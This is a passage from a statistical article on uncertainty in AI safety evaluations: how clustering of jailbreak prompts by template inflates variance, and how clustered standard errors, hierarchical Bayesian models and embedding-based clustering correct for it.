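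The intervals that miss the true rate are about equally likely to be too high or too low. In roughly 15% of tests, there are at least 14 failures and the whole interval lies above the true rate. In another 15%, there are at most two failures and the whole interval lies below it, compared with 1.3% of tests when prompts are independent. About one test in 13 has no failures, usually because the 40 templates happened to include none that cause failures. With independent prompts, fewer than one test in 3,000 would have no failures.

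If the evaluator uses the same ten requests in all 40 templates, each prompt also shares its request with 39 others. Suppose r is 0.3 for two prompts with the same template and 0.1 for two prompts with the same request. The covariances between prompts with the same request add a second term, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 + 39 × 0.1 = 7.6. The effective sample size falls from 108 to 53, so reusing requests can add as much variance as reusing templates.

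All of this applies to claims about templates in general. If the evaluator wants the failure rate for these 40 templates over all possible requests, differences between templates don't add error, and the standard error is 16% smaller than the binomial one.

### Clusters of unequal size

Real clusters vary in size. A cluster with m prompts contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so large clusters contribute far more covariance than small ones. If cluster c has m_c prompts, the m in the design effect becomes

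Σ m_c² / n,

which is the cluster size averaged over prompts instead of over clusters. The two averages are equal only if all clusters have the same size.

Suppose the 400 prompts still come from 40 templates, but ten templates have 31 variants each and the other thirty have 3 each. The mean template size is still ten when averaged over templates, but it is 24.7 when averaged over prompts. With r = 0.3, the design effect is therefore 8.1, the effective sample size is 49, and coverage falls to about 51%.

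Evaluators who correct for clusters often overlook differences in cluster size. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance with questions generated from a set of rules. It has a mean of about 45 questions per rule and within-rule correlations around 0.9. Its reported design effect of about 40 uses the mean, so it is too low if some rules produced many more questions than others. Even this design effect increases the half-width of the 95% interval from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

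The harmful-knowledge test in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, has 200 queries. Of these, 66 come from a single source and form 28 groups of near-duplicates. The largest groups have 12, 9, 7 and 4 members, and 18 groups have only one. Counting each group once leaves 162 distinct queries, so *FUSE* widens its intervals by a factor of √(200/162) = 1.11. This factor is too small if near-duplicates always fail together (r = 1), because the largest group then moves the average twelve times as much as a single query does. In that case, the formula gives a design effect of 2.43 for all 200 queries, an effective sample size of 82 and a factor of 1.56. The factor of 1.11 is right if r is about 0.16, or for a test that keeps just one query from each group.

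The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a more general formula. If prompt i has weight w_i and prompts i and j have correlation R_ij, the effective sample size is (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i w_j R_ij, where the second sum runs over all pairs, including each prompt paired with itself. With equal weights and a single r within clusters, this gives the design effect above. The leaderboard measures R by the share of building blocks that two jailbreaks have in common. This is a convenient substitute for correlation, but jailbreaks built from the same parts don't necessarily succeed on the same occasions.

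### More prompts from the same templates

With 40 templates and r = 0.3, an evaluator whose effective sample size is too small gains very little by generating more variants, even though a language model can write them in minutes. The coverage figures below use the normal approximation and assume that she analyses the prompts as if they were independent.

| Variants per template | Prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size | Coverage of 95% interval |
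|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.0 | 40 | 95% |
| 10 | 400 | 3.7 | 108 | 69% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 30.7 | 130 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 300.7 | 133 | 9% |

The effective sample size can never exceed J/r, which is 133 for these 40 templates. Going from ten variants per template to a thousand makes the estimate only slightly more precise, but it makes the Beta interval ten times narrower. The posterior converges to the average failure rate of the 40 templates, which typically differs from the rate for all templates by 1.2 percentage points. Adding templates helps much more than adding variants. The effective sample size of 400 prompts is 211 with 100 templates of four variants each, and 400 with 400 templates of one variant each.

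Bayesians often justify credible intervals in large samples by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. If the model is correct and some regularity conditions hold, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with the same spread as that estimate's sampling error. Posterior probability and coverage then agree, whatever smooth prior the evaluator started from. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that when the model is wrong, the posterior still becomes normal, but its spread need not match the sampling error. It concentrates on the parameter whose distribution is closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much worse a model predicts the data than the true distribution does).

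To apply their result here, take the m outcomes from one template as a single observation, so that the observations are independent. The Beta-Bernoulli model gives s failures in that block the log-likelihood

s log θ + (m − s) log(1 − θ).

Its expected value is largest at θ = p, so the posterior concentrates on the right failure rate. The width of the posterior depends on the curvature of the expected log-likelihood at that point, which is V = m/[p(1 − p)] per template. The sampling error depends in addition on how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from template to template. The slope at p is (s − mp)/[p(1 − p)], and because the failures in a block are correlated, its variance is D = V × [1 + (m − 1)r]. With J templates, therefore:

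- The posterior variance is 1/(JV) = p(1 − p)/(Jm).
- The sampling variance is D/(JV²) = [p(1 − p)/(Jm)] × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The ratio between them is the design effect. It doesn't depend on J, so adding templates with ten variants each makes the estimate more precise but leaves coverage at 69%. In large samples, changing the prior doesn't help either. Kleijn and van der Vaart give a simpler example, in which an analyst assumes that normal data have variance 1 when the true variance is σ². Depending on σ², the coverage of her credible interval can be arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1.

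### Estimating the clustering from the results

An evaluator who knows which prompts belong together can estimate the extra variance without knowing r. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard method from the social sciences into the evaluation of language models. He starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of prompts in the same cluster:

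SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where s_i is the score on prompt i, s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over ordered pairs of different prompts within a cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

In the running example of 8 failures in 400 prompts, the Beta posterior is Beta(9, 393) however the failures are spread across templates, but the clustered standard error depends on that spread. If the 8 failures fall in eight different templates, the clustered standard error is 0.63 percentage points, slightly below the ordinary standard error of 0.70. It rises to 1.38 if two templates have four failures each, and to 1.97 if one template has all eight.

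Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three tests. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of 3.5, which for clusters of ten corresponds to a within-cluster correlation of 0.28. The running example's r = 0.3 is therefore close to the correlation among results on the same mathematics problem in ten languages.

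The method needs a fair number of clusters because it estimates the variation between clusters from those in the test. Qiu examined a related method, the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters. It is available in Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results. With 100 mathematics problems from ten templates, its nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, coverage was 53% with 40 tasks from two repositories. It was zero when all 40 tasks came from one repository, because a single cluster shows no variation between clusters.

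Rare failures make the problem worse. In the exact calculation above, an average of only 2.5 of the 40 templates worked on the model, so the estimate of clustering rests on two or three templates. If no template produces a failure, the clustered and ordinary standard errors are both zero.

### How strong the correlation is in practice

Qiu also tested the design effect directly on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing names and numbers. He repeatedly drew 100-problem tests from the same pool, varying the number of templates. With 100 templates, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across tests, and ordinary 95% intervals covered the pool's score 99% of the time. Coverage exceeded 95% because the draws used up much of a finite pool. With ten templates of ten problems each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points and coverage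 was 51%, although the intervals were about as wide as before.

The formula predicts this closely. Qiu estimated r = 0.74 from other problems, which gives a design effect of 7.7 for clusters of ten and predicted coverage of 52%. When he widened the ordinary intervals by a factor of the square root of the design effect, coverage on the clustered tests returned to 93–98%. His correlation is high partly because he averaged 16 answers to each problem, which removes much of the randomness in the model's answers. With one answer per problem, the outcomes would be less correlated.

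Sharing a source sometimes matters less. On SWE-bench Verified, the median correlation between tasks from the same repository was only 0.034, and drawing 40 tasks from a single repository instead of at random lowered coverage from 95% to 83%.

Results from jailbreak tests fall between these two cases. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three models, using the same 50 AdvBench requests for each attack, for 400 outcomes per model. They chose requests without near-duplicates, but the outcomes still cluster by attack. On Vicuna, with a language model as judge, success rates ranged from 6% for translation into rarely used languages to 100% for persuasive rewording. Comparing the spread of the eight rates with the spread expected by chance gives a within-attack correlation of about 0.13 for Llama 2, 0.20 for Qwen3 and 0.30 for Vicuna.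 For a claim about attacks of this kind in general, each model's 400 outcomes therefore have an effective sample size of roughly 25 to 55.

These correlations are rough because they come from only eight attacks, which had unequal chances to succeed. Some attacks produced one response per request, while others produced up to 25 and submitted the best, so part of the variation between attacks reflects the number of responses tried. The estimates also omit the correlation between results for the same request, which would lower the effective sample size further.

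Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, separated several sources of dependence in a much larger experiment. They took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three domains of harm and three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An attacking model then generated 100 prompts from each version, refined them with PAIR and tried them on five target models. Removing invalid responses left 20,812 results, of which about 17% were successful attacks.

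They fitted a mixed model, a regression in which each target model, harm domain and instruction template has its own random shift in the log-odds of success. The variances of these shifts can be converted to correlations in two ways. On the log-odds scale, the remaining variance in a logistic model is π²/3, or 3.29, and each correlation is the shift's variance divided by the total variance of 3.43. The design effect, however, requires the correlation between the 0/1 outcomes themselves. A small shift in log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times the shift, so this correlation is approximately the shift's variance times p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is 0.14.

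| What two attacks share | Variance (log-odds) | Correlation (log-odds scale) | Correlation (0/1 outcomes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.074 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| Harm domain | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Instruction template | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Even a correlation of 0.003 matters here because the clusters are very large. Each target model received about 830 valid attacks per instruction template, so the design effect from templates alone is 1 + 829 × 0.003, or about 3.5. This is close to the 3.7 of the running example, where the correlation is a hundred times larger but the clusters have only ten members. If the evaluator also treats the three harm domains as a sample of possible domains, the design effect rises to between 12 and 13, and the 4,160 or so attacks on one model provide about as much information as 330 independent ones. The variance due to the target model does not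 affect an interval for a single model.

The template figure probably understates the dependence. Two of Feffer and colleagues' predictors, whether the instructions contain examples and whether they define harm, are the same in every version of a template, so they absorb some of the differences between templates. The regression also has no random shift for each of the 45 versions. If the 100 attacks generated from one version resemble one another for reasons the other terms don't capture, the model treats that resemblance as independent variation. Five templates and three domains are also too few to estimate a variance well.

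In all of these studies, the researchers knew in advance which prompts belonged together. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) looked for related prompts without knowing the groups. They recorded which of up to 14 models succeeded on each prompt in four tests of language and reasoning, and called two prompts similar if the same models succeeded on both. Then they shuffled each model's results across prompts, which preserves its average score but removes any connection between prompts. Prompts were significantly more similar in the real results than in the shuffled ones on all four tests, though on three of them this depended on which measure the researchers used.

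Some of this similarity must come from difficulty, since most models fail hard prompts and few fail easy ones, so it does not translate into a design effect. Ailem and colleagues also compared the prompts' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and found that closeness in meaning predicted similar results only on a summarisation test. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, similarity between the prompts' texts did not predict similar results, but similarity between people's written explanations of why a model had gone wrong did. For example, questions on unrelated subjects had similar results because they all required arithmetic. Jailbreaks with no wording in common could similarly depend on one weakness in a model's safety training, and an evaluator who groups them by template would then count them as independent.

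## Which models account for related prompts?

Clustered standard errors widen an interval according to the spread of failures in the test, which is hard to estimate when only two or three templates have failed. A hierarchical model adds the assumption that each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a distribution shared by all clusters. The evaluator estimates the rates and the distribution together. Bowyer and colleagues use the simplest model of this kind, which adds one level to the Beta-Bernoulli posterior.

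### The hierarchical Beta-binomial model

For a test built from templates, the model generates the results in four steps:

1. An overall failure rate θ comes from a uniform prior.
2. A concentration parameter d, which can be any positive number, comes from a Gamma(1, 1) prior, whose density is e⁻ᵈ.
3. Each template t gets its own failure rate θₜ from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).
4. Each prompt in template t fails with probability θₜ, independently of the others.

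The evaluator wants to know θ, the average failure rate over all templates the shared distribution could produce, including those not in the test.

The Beta distribution in the third step has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1). The within-cluster correlation is this variance divided by θ(1 − θ), so

r = 1/(d + 1).

If d is very large, all templates have nearly the same failure rate and the prompts are almost independent. If d is close to zero, nearly every template either always fails or never fails. The running example's r = 0.3 corresponds to d = 2.33.

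Averaging over the unknown θₜ gives the probability of s failures in m prompts from one template:

P(s) = C(m, s) × B(dθ + s, d(1 − θ) + m − s) / B(dθ, d(1 − θ)).

Here C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s prompts out of m, and B(a, b) is the integral of xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. The formula is the beta-binomial distribution. Pólya's urn also produces this distribution if each template has a fresh urn with dθ red and d(1 − θ) white balls. With θ = 2% and d = 1, a template with ten prompts has a 94.3% chance of no failures, compared with 81.7% for ten independent prompts. The chance of exactly four failures is 0.49% for the template and 0.003% for the independent prompts.

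### Fitting it to eight failures

The posterior for θ has no simple formula, so Bowyer and colleagues approximate it by importance sampling. They draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the priors and weight each pair by the probability of the observed results given that pair, which is the product of P(s) over all templates. They then resample the values of θ in proportion to these weights. The 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled values.

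Suppose the 8 failures in the running example come from two of the 40 templates, with four failures each. Under the pair θ = 2% and d = 1, the probability of the observed result is 94.3% for each of the 38 templates without failures and 0.49% for each of the other two. With θ = 20% and the same d, these probabilities are 53.8% and 4.2%. Multiplying the probabilities across all 40 templates gives the first pair about 26 million times the weight of the second.

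Numerical integration gives the result that a very large number of draws would approach. The posterior mean of θ is about 3.1%, and the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, nearly three times the width of the ordinary Beta interval. The mean is higher than the observed 2% because the evidence comes from only two failing templates, which gives the posterior a long right tail. Since the prior for θ is uniform, only about 850 of 10,000 draws fall below 8.5%, and these carry nearly all the weight. An evaluator studying much rarer failures would need more draws.

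The model also estimates a failure rate for each template. Given θ and d, a template with s failures in m prompts has an expected rate of (dθ + s)/(d + m). With the plausible values θ = 3% and d = 0.75, the expected rate is 37% for the templates with four failures and 0.2% for those with none. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because each estimate combines the template's own results with results from the other templates.

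A cluster bootstrap gives quite a different result, a 95% interval from 0% to 5%. How often the two failing templates appear varies between resamples of 40 templates, and about 13% of resamples contain neither, so the interval's lower end is 0%. A failure rate of 0% is impossible, because the test has already produced failures.

### The prior on clustering

If the 8 failures come from eight different templates, nothing in the results suggests clustering. The interval should then be close to the ordinary one, but with the Gamma(1, 1) prior it isn't. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for both splits, with posterior means in brackets. The last column uses a uniform prior on the correlation r, from 0 to 1, instead of the Gamma prior.

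| How the failures fall | Ordinary Beta posterior | Hierarchical, Gamma(1, 1) prior on d | Hierarchical, uniform prior on r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in each of two templates | 1.0–3.9% (2.2%) | 0.6–8.5% (3.1%) | 0.5–8.6% (3.1%) |
| One in each of eight templates | 1.0–3.9% (2.2%) | 2.0–9.4% (4.8%) | 1.2–5.4% (2.7%) |

The Gamma prior puts 90% probability on correlations above 0.3 and only about 1 in 8,000 on correlations below 0.1. Even after eight failures in eight different templates, the posterior median of r is about 0.24. The model also overestimates θ. When templates differ strongly, most of them never fail, so an overall failure rate of 2% would produce failures in only a few of the 40. Failures in eight templates therefore push the estimate of θ up.

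If prompts are independent and fail 2% of the time, an average test has 8 failures spread over about seven templates. This is close to the second row of the table, where the interval starts at the true rate. A test with a few more failures, all in different templates, would give an interval entirely above the true rate. A hierarchical model can therefore be badly calibrated on weakly clustered data, even though it allows for independence as a limiting case. The uniform prior on r largely avoids the problem here and barely changes the interval when failures are clustered.

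Evaluators would often see weak correlations. The correlations calculated above ranged from 0.13 to 0.30 in Nguyen and colleagues' jailbreak tests and were around 0.01 or less in Feffer and colleagues' much larger experiment. The Gamma(1, 1) prior gives at most 10% probability to correlations of 0.30 or below, and almost none to correlations of 0.01 or below.

### A simulation with clustered questions

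Bowyer and colleagues tested the hierarchical model by simulation, using the same numbers of questions and repetitions as their simulation of independent questions. They drew an overall rate and a concentration parameter from the priors above, then a rate for each cluster, then the outcomes. For each simulated test, they computed intervals that ignored the clusters (normal approximation, bootstrap, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and ordinary Beta) and intervals that accounted for them.

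Only the hierarchical model's intervals had the right coverage across test sizes. Clustered standard errors and every method that ignored the clusters failed in small tests. For a given coverage, the Bayesian intervals tended to be narrower than those from the normal approximation and the bootstrap.

The hierarchical model had an advantage over the other methods because it generated the simulated data. This guarantees that its intervals have correct coverage on average, as it did for the ordinary Beta interval earlier. The simulation is therefore good evidence against clustered standard errors in small tests, but weak evidence that the hierarchical model would work on real templates.

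Bowyer and colleagues partly addressed this by trying the alternative distributions and fixed values for the overall rate that they had used in their simulations of independent questions, and coverage stayed close to nominal. But they still drew each cluster's rate from a Beta distribution and the concentration parameter from Gamma(1, 1). They did not test weak clustering, which causes the problem in the table above, or other distributions of cluster rates, such as a mixture of templates that never fail and templates that fail about a third of the time.

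Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available frequentist method for this kind of clustered data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* has since compared several in simulations of texts grouped by author. Formula-based intervals were accurate when they used the effective sample size and also adjusted the degrees of freedom, which widens the interval to account for estimating the variance from few groups. The usual adjustment replaces 1.96 with a multiplier from the t distribution, where the degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus one. The multiplier is 2.02 with 40 templates, which makes little difference, but 2.78 with five.

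The same simulations included a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples authors and then texts within each author. It was more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when authors had written a moderate number of texts each, but too conservative when they had written only a few. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a related method for agents that operate apps. It first computes a success rate for each app, then resamples the scenarios, their configurations and the repeated runs within each app. It doesn't resample the apps, so the interval applies only to the apps tested.

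### Multilevel regression

The Beta-binomial model allows only one kind of cluster, but prompts may share a template, a request and a harm category all at once. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a more general framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute. It uses multilevel regression, which models the log-odds of each outcome as a sum of effects. For a jailbreak test with ten requests reused in 40 templates, an evaluator could write

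log-odds of failure = μ + template effect + request effect.

The template effects come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ₁, and the request effects from another with standard deviation σ₂. The evaluator estimates both standard deviations along with μ. Unlike the Beta-binomial model, this regression can represent the correlation between two prompts that put the same request in different templates.

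The software estimates the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which takes a long series of dependent random steps through the possible parameter values. Luettgau and colleagues recommend running four separate chains and checking that they converge on the same distribution. They also compare models using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a model would predict new data by measuring how well it explains the existing data and subtracting a penalty for its effective number of parameters.

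Converting μ directly to a failure rate gives the rate for a typical template, which can be far below the average when failures are concentrated in a few templates. If μ = −6 and the template effects have a standard deviation of 2, with no request effects, a typical template fails on 0.25% of requests. The average failure rate across templates is 1.4%, nearly six times higher. To estimate a rate comparable with θ, the evaluator must average the failure probabilities over the distribution of effects.

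Luettgau and colleagues illustrate the framework with three examples. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their statistical model estimated accuracy at 47% for coding, with a 95% interval of 44–49%, and 84% for reasoning, with an interval of 83–85%. Its estimate of overall accuracy was about two-thirds, midway between the two domains. Pooling all the answers would give 78%, because there were more reasoning questions. The pooled figure is the accuracy on this particular collection of questions, while the model's overall estimate applies to a population in which the two domains count equally.

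The model's 95% intervals nearly match ordinary binomial 95% intervals for the same data, which run from about 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. The paper reports that conventional standard errors were much narrower than the model's intervals and could make evaluators overconfident, but it compares bars of one standard error with 95% intervals. The close match is unsurprising because the model treats questions within a domain as independent. It would not detect clustering among RACE-H questions about the same passage, for example.

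The second example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding tests and two reasoning tests. Conventional t-tests showed significant differences on one coding test and one reasoning test, and the hierarchical model's intervals for the two systems did not overlap on those same two tests. The paper's intervals therefore do not support the claim in the AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary that the model showed no meaningful differences in cases where t-tests had shown significant ones.

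The third example used GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the agents either succeeded every time or failed every time. A Beta-binomial regression, in which each task has its own success rate, had a better WAIC than a binomial regression without that extra variation. This is evidence that success rates varied between tasks by more than the binomial model allowed. Luettgau and colleagues did not measure coverage, which is how often the intervals would contain the true rate.

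They also propose treating two models as equivalent when one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A safety evaluator should not adopt this rule. With a uniform prior, a model that fails 8 of 400 prompts has an interval from 1.0% to 3.9%, and a second model that fails 1 of 40 has an interval from 0.6% to 12.9%. The second interval contains the first because the second test was small, and the second model could still fail three times as often as the first.

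The example priors would also need to change for rare failures. In the first two examples, the prior for the overall log-odds is centred on a rate of 50%, and its main component puts 95% of the probability between 12% and 88%. The standard deviation of the domain effects has a prior with a scale of 0.1. At a failure rate of 2%, effects of that size correspond to domain rates between about 1.8% and 2.2% and a within-cluster correlation of roughly 0.0002. Bowyer and colleagues' prior, by contrast, makes strong clustering very likely.

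Large amounts of data can override such a prior, as in the first example, where the two domains differed far more than a scale of 0.1 would suggest. Eight failures are too few to override it. If an evaluator used the same scale for template effects and saw four failures in each of two templates, the evaluator would still infer almost no clustering from the posterior. Yet that split is about six million times more probable with θ = 2% and d = 1 than with independent prompts failing at the same rate. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting the model, which would reveal the problem.

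*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which also uses the HiBayES software, compares hierarchical regression with ordinary intervals, an item-level bootstrap and a cluster bootstrap. The paper reports that ignoring the hierarchy biased the performance estimates and could produce spurious differences between models. On an agent benchmark, the regression's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. Stable estimates are useful when tests are expensive, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable, even when the prior is wrong.

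### Clusters from the text of the prompts

All of these methods need cluster labels, but an evaluator who inherits a test set may not know which prompts share a template or an author. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) proposes inferring the clusters from the prompts' embeddings, so that prompts with similar meanings fall in the same cluster.

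They first tested 15 sets of prompts for clustering with the Hopkins statistic. To compute it, they placed random points uniformly over the region that the embeddings occupy and measured the distance from each point to the nearest prompt. They also measured the distance from a sample of real prompts to their nearest neighbours. The statistic is

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw),

where the u are the distances from the random points and the w are the distances between prompts. If the prompts were spread uniformly, the two kinds of distance would be similar and H would be about 0.5. In tightly clustered data, w is small and H approaches 1.

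The sets' scores ranged from 0.609, for the copyright prompts in HarmBench, to 0.896, for world-history questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Four sets from Garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, scored between 0.726 and 0.880.

These values show that the embeddings are not uniformly spread. This is a weak finding because ordinary text occupies a small part of the space of possible embeddings, so a random point will usually be far from any prompt even if no two prompts are near-duplicates. The statistic can also miss obvious groups. Llewellyn and colleagues describe the HarmBench copyright prompts as forming highly discrete groups when plotted, yet this set has the lowest score. Similar wording also need not lead to similar outcomes, as Ailem and colleagues found on three of their four tests.

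The model treats the number of clusters, S, as unknown. For each possible S, an algorithm repeatedly merges the groups of prompts with the most similar embeddings until S groups remain. Prompts in a cluster share one failure rate, which has a uniform prior. The model draws S from a prior, draws the cluster rates given the results, and averages those rates, weighting each cluster equally. As in Bowyer and colleagues' method, importance weights favour the draws that fit the results best. The results therefore affect the number of clusters, but not how prompts are grouped for a given number.

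Llewellyn and colleagues call their prior for S relatively diffuse, but it is narrow for a large test. With 400 prompts, it has a mean of 201 clusters and a standard deviation of 14. If the prompts came from 40 templates, the correct number would be more than 11 standard deviations below the mean, and 10,000 draws would essentially never include it. They tried other priors on their own tests, which had 36 to 64 prompts, and found that only particularly informative priors changed the results. An evaluator with a larger test would need to choose the prior again.

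### Results on Garak

The researchers applied the method to Pythia and Mamba, two language models with 2.8 billion parameters each, using four Garak tests. The tests were meant to make the models produce terminal control codes, stop repeating a word and output other text, follow instructions hidden in a translation task, and recommend nonexistent JavaScript packages. The researchers ran each test 25 times on each model. Success rates ranged from about 4% on the JavaScript test to 70% on the repetition test.

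Five-fold cross-validation tested how well each model, fitted to four-fifths of the prompts, predicted results for the rest. Clustering by embeddings reduced the mean absolute error by 4–73%. For Mamba, the error fell from 45.5 to 12.2 on the control-code test but only from 22.5 to 21.7 on the translation test. Clustering also improved the expected log density, which is higher when a model gives more probability to the results that occurred. On both measures, it usually scored close to a model with clusters labelled by people.

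This is good evidence that the clusters help predict the results of related prompts, but much weaker evidence about coverage. The researchers spread each human-labelled cluster across the five parts, so a held-out prompt usually had close relatives among those used for fitting. A model can predict such prompts well and still give intervals that are far too narrow for new kinds of attack. Testing coverage would require simulations with known rates, or leaving out whole clusters and checking the intervals against them.

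The embedding-based model's intervals may be too narrow. On the control-code test, the conventional interval for Mamba's success rate was 22–40%, and the embedding-based model gave 24–28%. Correcting for related prompts normally widens an interval, but this one narrowed because Llewellyn and colleagues estimate the average of the clusters in the test. The variance of that average includes uncertainty about each observed cluster's rate but not about clusters the test missed. With enough repeated runs, the interval would shrink almost to a point, however much the clusters differed.

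Giving each cluster equal weight also changes the target population. In the earlier test of 400 prompts, ten templates had 31 variants each and thirty had three each. If one large template produces all 8 failures, the average over prompts is 2%, but the average over templates is 0.6%. If the failures come from three small templates, with 3, 3 and 2 failures, the average over prompts is still 2%, but the average over templates is 6.7%. Equal weights are sensible if the evaluator cares about kinds of attack, but the resulting average doesn't estimate the failure rate for prompts in the proportions that the test set or an attacker supplies.

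On the control-code test, this choice affected which model scored higher. The conventional averages were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. The embedding-based model narrowed the gap to 26% against 24%, and human-labelled clusters reversed the order, with Mamba at 20% and Pythia at 23%. None of these comparisons is wrong, since each applies to a different population of prompts.

When every prompt has only one output, the uniform prior on each cluster's rate can also distort the estimated average, because it adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary non-failure per cluster. In the running example with 40 equal templates, 2% of the outputs were unsafe, but the estimated average becomes (8 + 40)/(400 + 80), or 10%. Bowyer and colleagues' model avoids this because its cluster rates share an overall rate that the data can lower. Llewellyn and colleagues' repeated runs also reduce the problem,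 but they introduce other difficulties.

Finally, they report that conventional methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. This factor is the number of prompts divided by the number of clusters of similar prompts the model inferred. It equals the design effect only if the clusters are the same size and all prompts in a cluster succeed or fail together. If outcomes within a cluster are only loosely related, the factor is too large a correction to an ordinary interval. For example, with clusters of 5.6 prompts and a within-cluster correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 2.4.

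### Which clusters to use

The choice of text representation alone can change the conclusion. On the repetition test with Pythia, embeddings from a small language model gave a success rate of 67% (interval 64–69%), while clustering the same prompts by their distinctive words gave 73% (interval 70–76%). The intervals do not overlap, even though they come from the same outputs. Each is calculated as if its similarity measure were correct, so neither includes the uncertainty about which measure to use.

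An evaluator who knows how the test set was made should use that knowledge first. If another test would use new templates, she should treat each template as a cluster, even if its prompts look unrelated. Reused requests need their own effects in the model. Harm categories that stay the same across tests should each have their own failure rate, and the overall rate should weight these rates to match the target population.

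Embeddings are more useful for finding near-duplicates that the documentation doesn't mention. An evaluator could fit the model with the recorded clusters, then with clusters from two or three text representations, and compare the intervals. A large difference would mean uncertainty about the clustering matters at least as much as sampling error.

### When clusters are few

Two or three clusters are too few for any method to estimate the variation between clusters well, which is why the cluster bootstrap did so badly in Qiu's tests with one or two repositories. The t-distribution adjustment reflects this uncertainty better, but its multiplier for two clusters is 12.7, which can make the interval too wide to be useful. A test with 40 templates can have the same problem if only two or three of them produce failures.

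A hierarchical model will still produce an interval of moderate width, but most of the information about clustering then comes from the prior. In the extreme case, 400 variants of a single template produce no failures. If the variants are independent, a uniform prior gives an upper limit of 0.9%. If a template either always fails or never does, the 400 results are equivalent to one trial, and the upper limit is 84%. The results fit both assumptions equally well.

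An evaluator with few clusters can use correlations from earlier tests to set the prior, as Qiu estimated r from other problems before predicting coverage. For jailbreak templates, she might report intervals under priors centred on 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If a release decision depends on the choice of prior, new templates will be more informative than more variants of the old ones.

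## Does running each prompt many times help?

Running a prompt again takes even less effort than rewording it. Because a model's output varies from run to run, each extra run gives the evaluator new information about that prompt, but none about prompts outside the test. The value of repeated runs depends on whether she wants the failure rate on her test set, on new prompts of the same kind, or against an attacker who keeps trying.

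### Two sources of error

Suppose the evaluator draws n prompts at random from a large pool and runs each m times. Prompt i fails with probability pᵢ on each run, independently of its other runs. The average of its m outcomes has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m around pᵢ, and pᵢ itself varies from prompt to prompt. Averaging over n independent prompts divides both variances by n:

variance of the observed rate = Var(pᵢ)/n + [average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(nm).

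The numerators are Wang's data variance and prediction variance. Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra prompts reduce both. The table applies the formula to the three pools described earlier, each with an average failure rate of 2%, and compares two designs that each produce 400 outputs. The last column gives the coverage of a 95% Beta interval with a uniform prior when the evaluator runs 40 prompts ten times each and treats the 400 outputs as independent.

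| Pool | Standard error, 400 prompts run once | Standard error, 40 prompts run ten times | Coverage, 40 prompts run ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 2% of the time | 0.70 points | 0.70 points | 95% |
| 4% of prompts fail half the time, the rest never | 0.70 points | 1.63 points | 60% |
| 2% of prompts always fail, the rest never | 0.70 points | 2.21 points | 36% |

In the third pool, repeated runs don't make the estimate more precise, because one run of each of the 40 prompts would give the same standard error, 2.21 points. About 45% of tests contain no failing prompt, so all 400 outputs are safe and the interval ends below 1%. Another 19% of tests contain at least two failing prompts, so the interval lies entirely above 2%.

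If the evaluator already has 400 prompts, running them again reduces the standard error. In the second pool, two runs per prompt lower it from 0.70 to 0.60 points, and ten runs lower it to 0.51. More runs cannot lower it below 0.49, the error from the choice of prompts.

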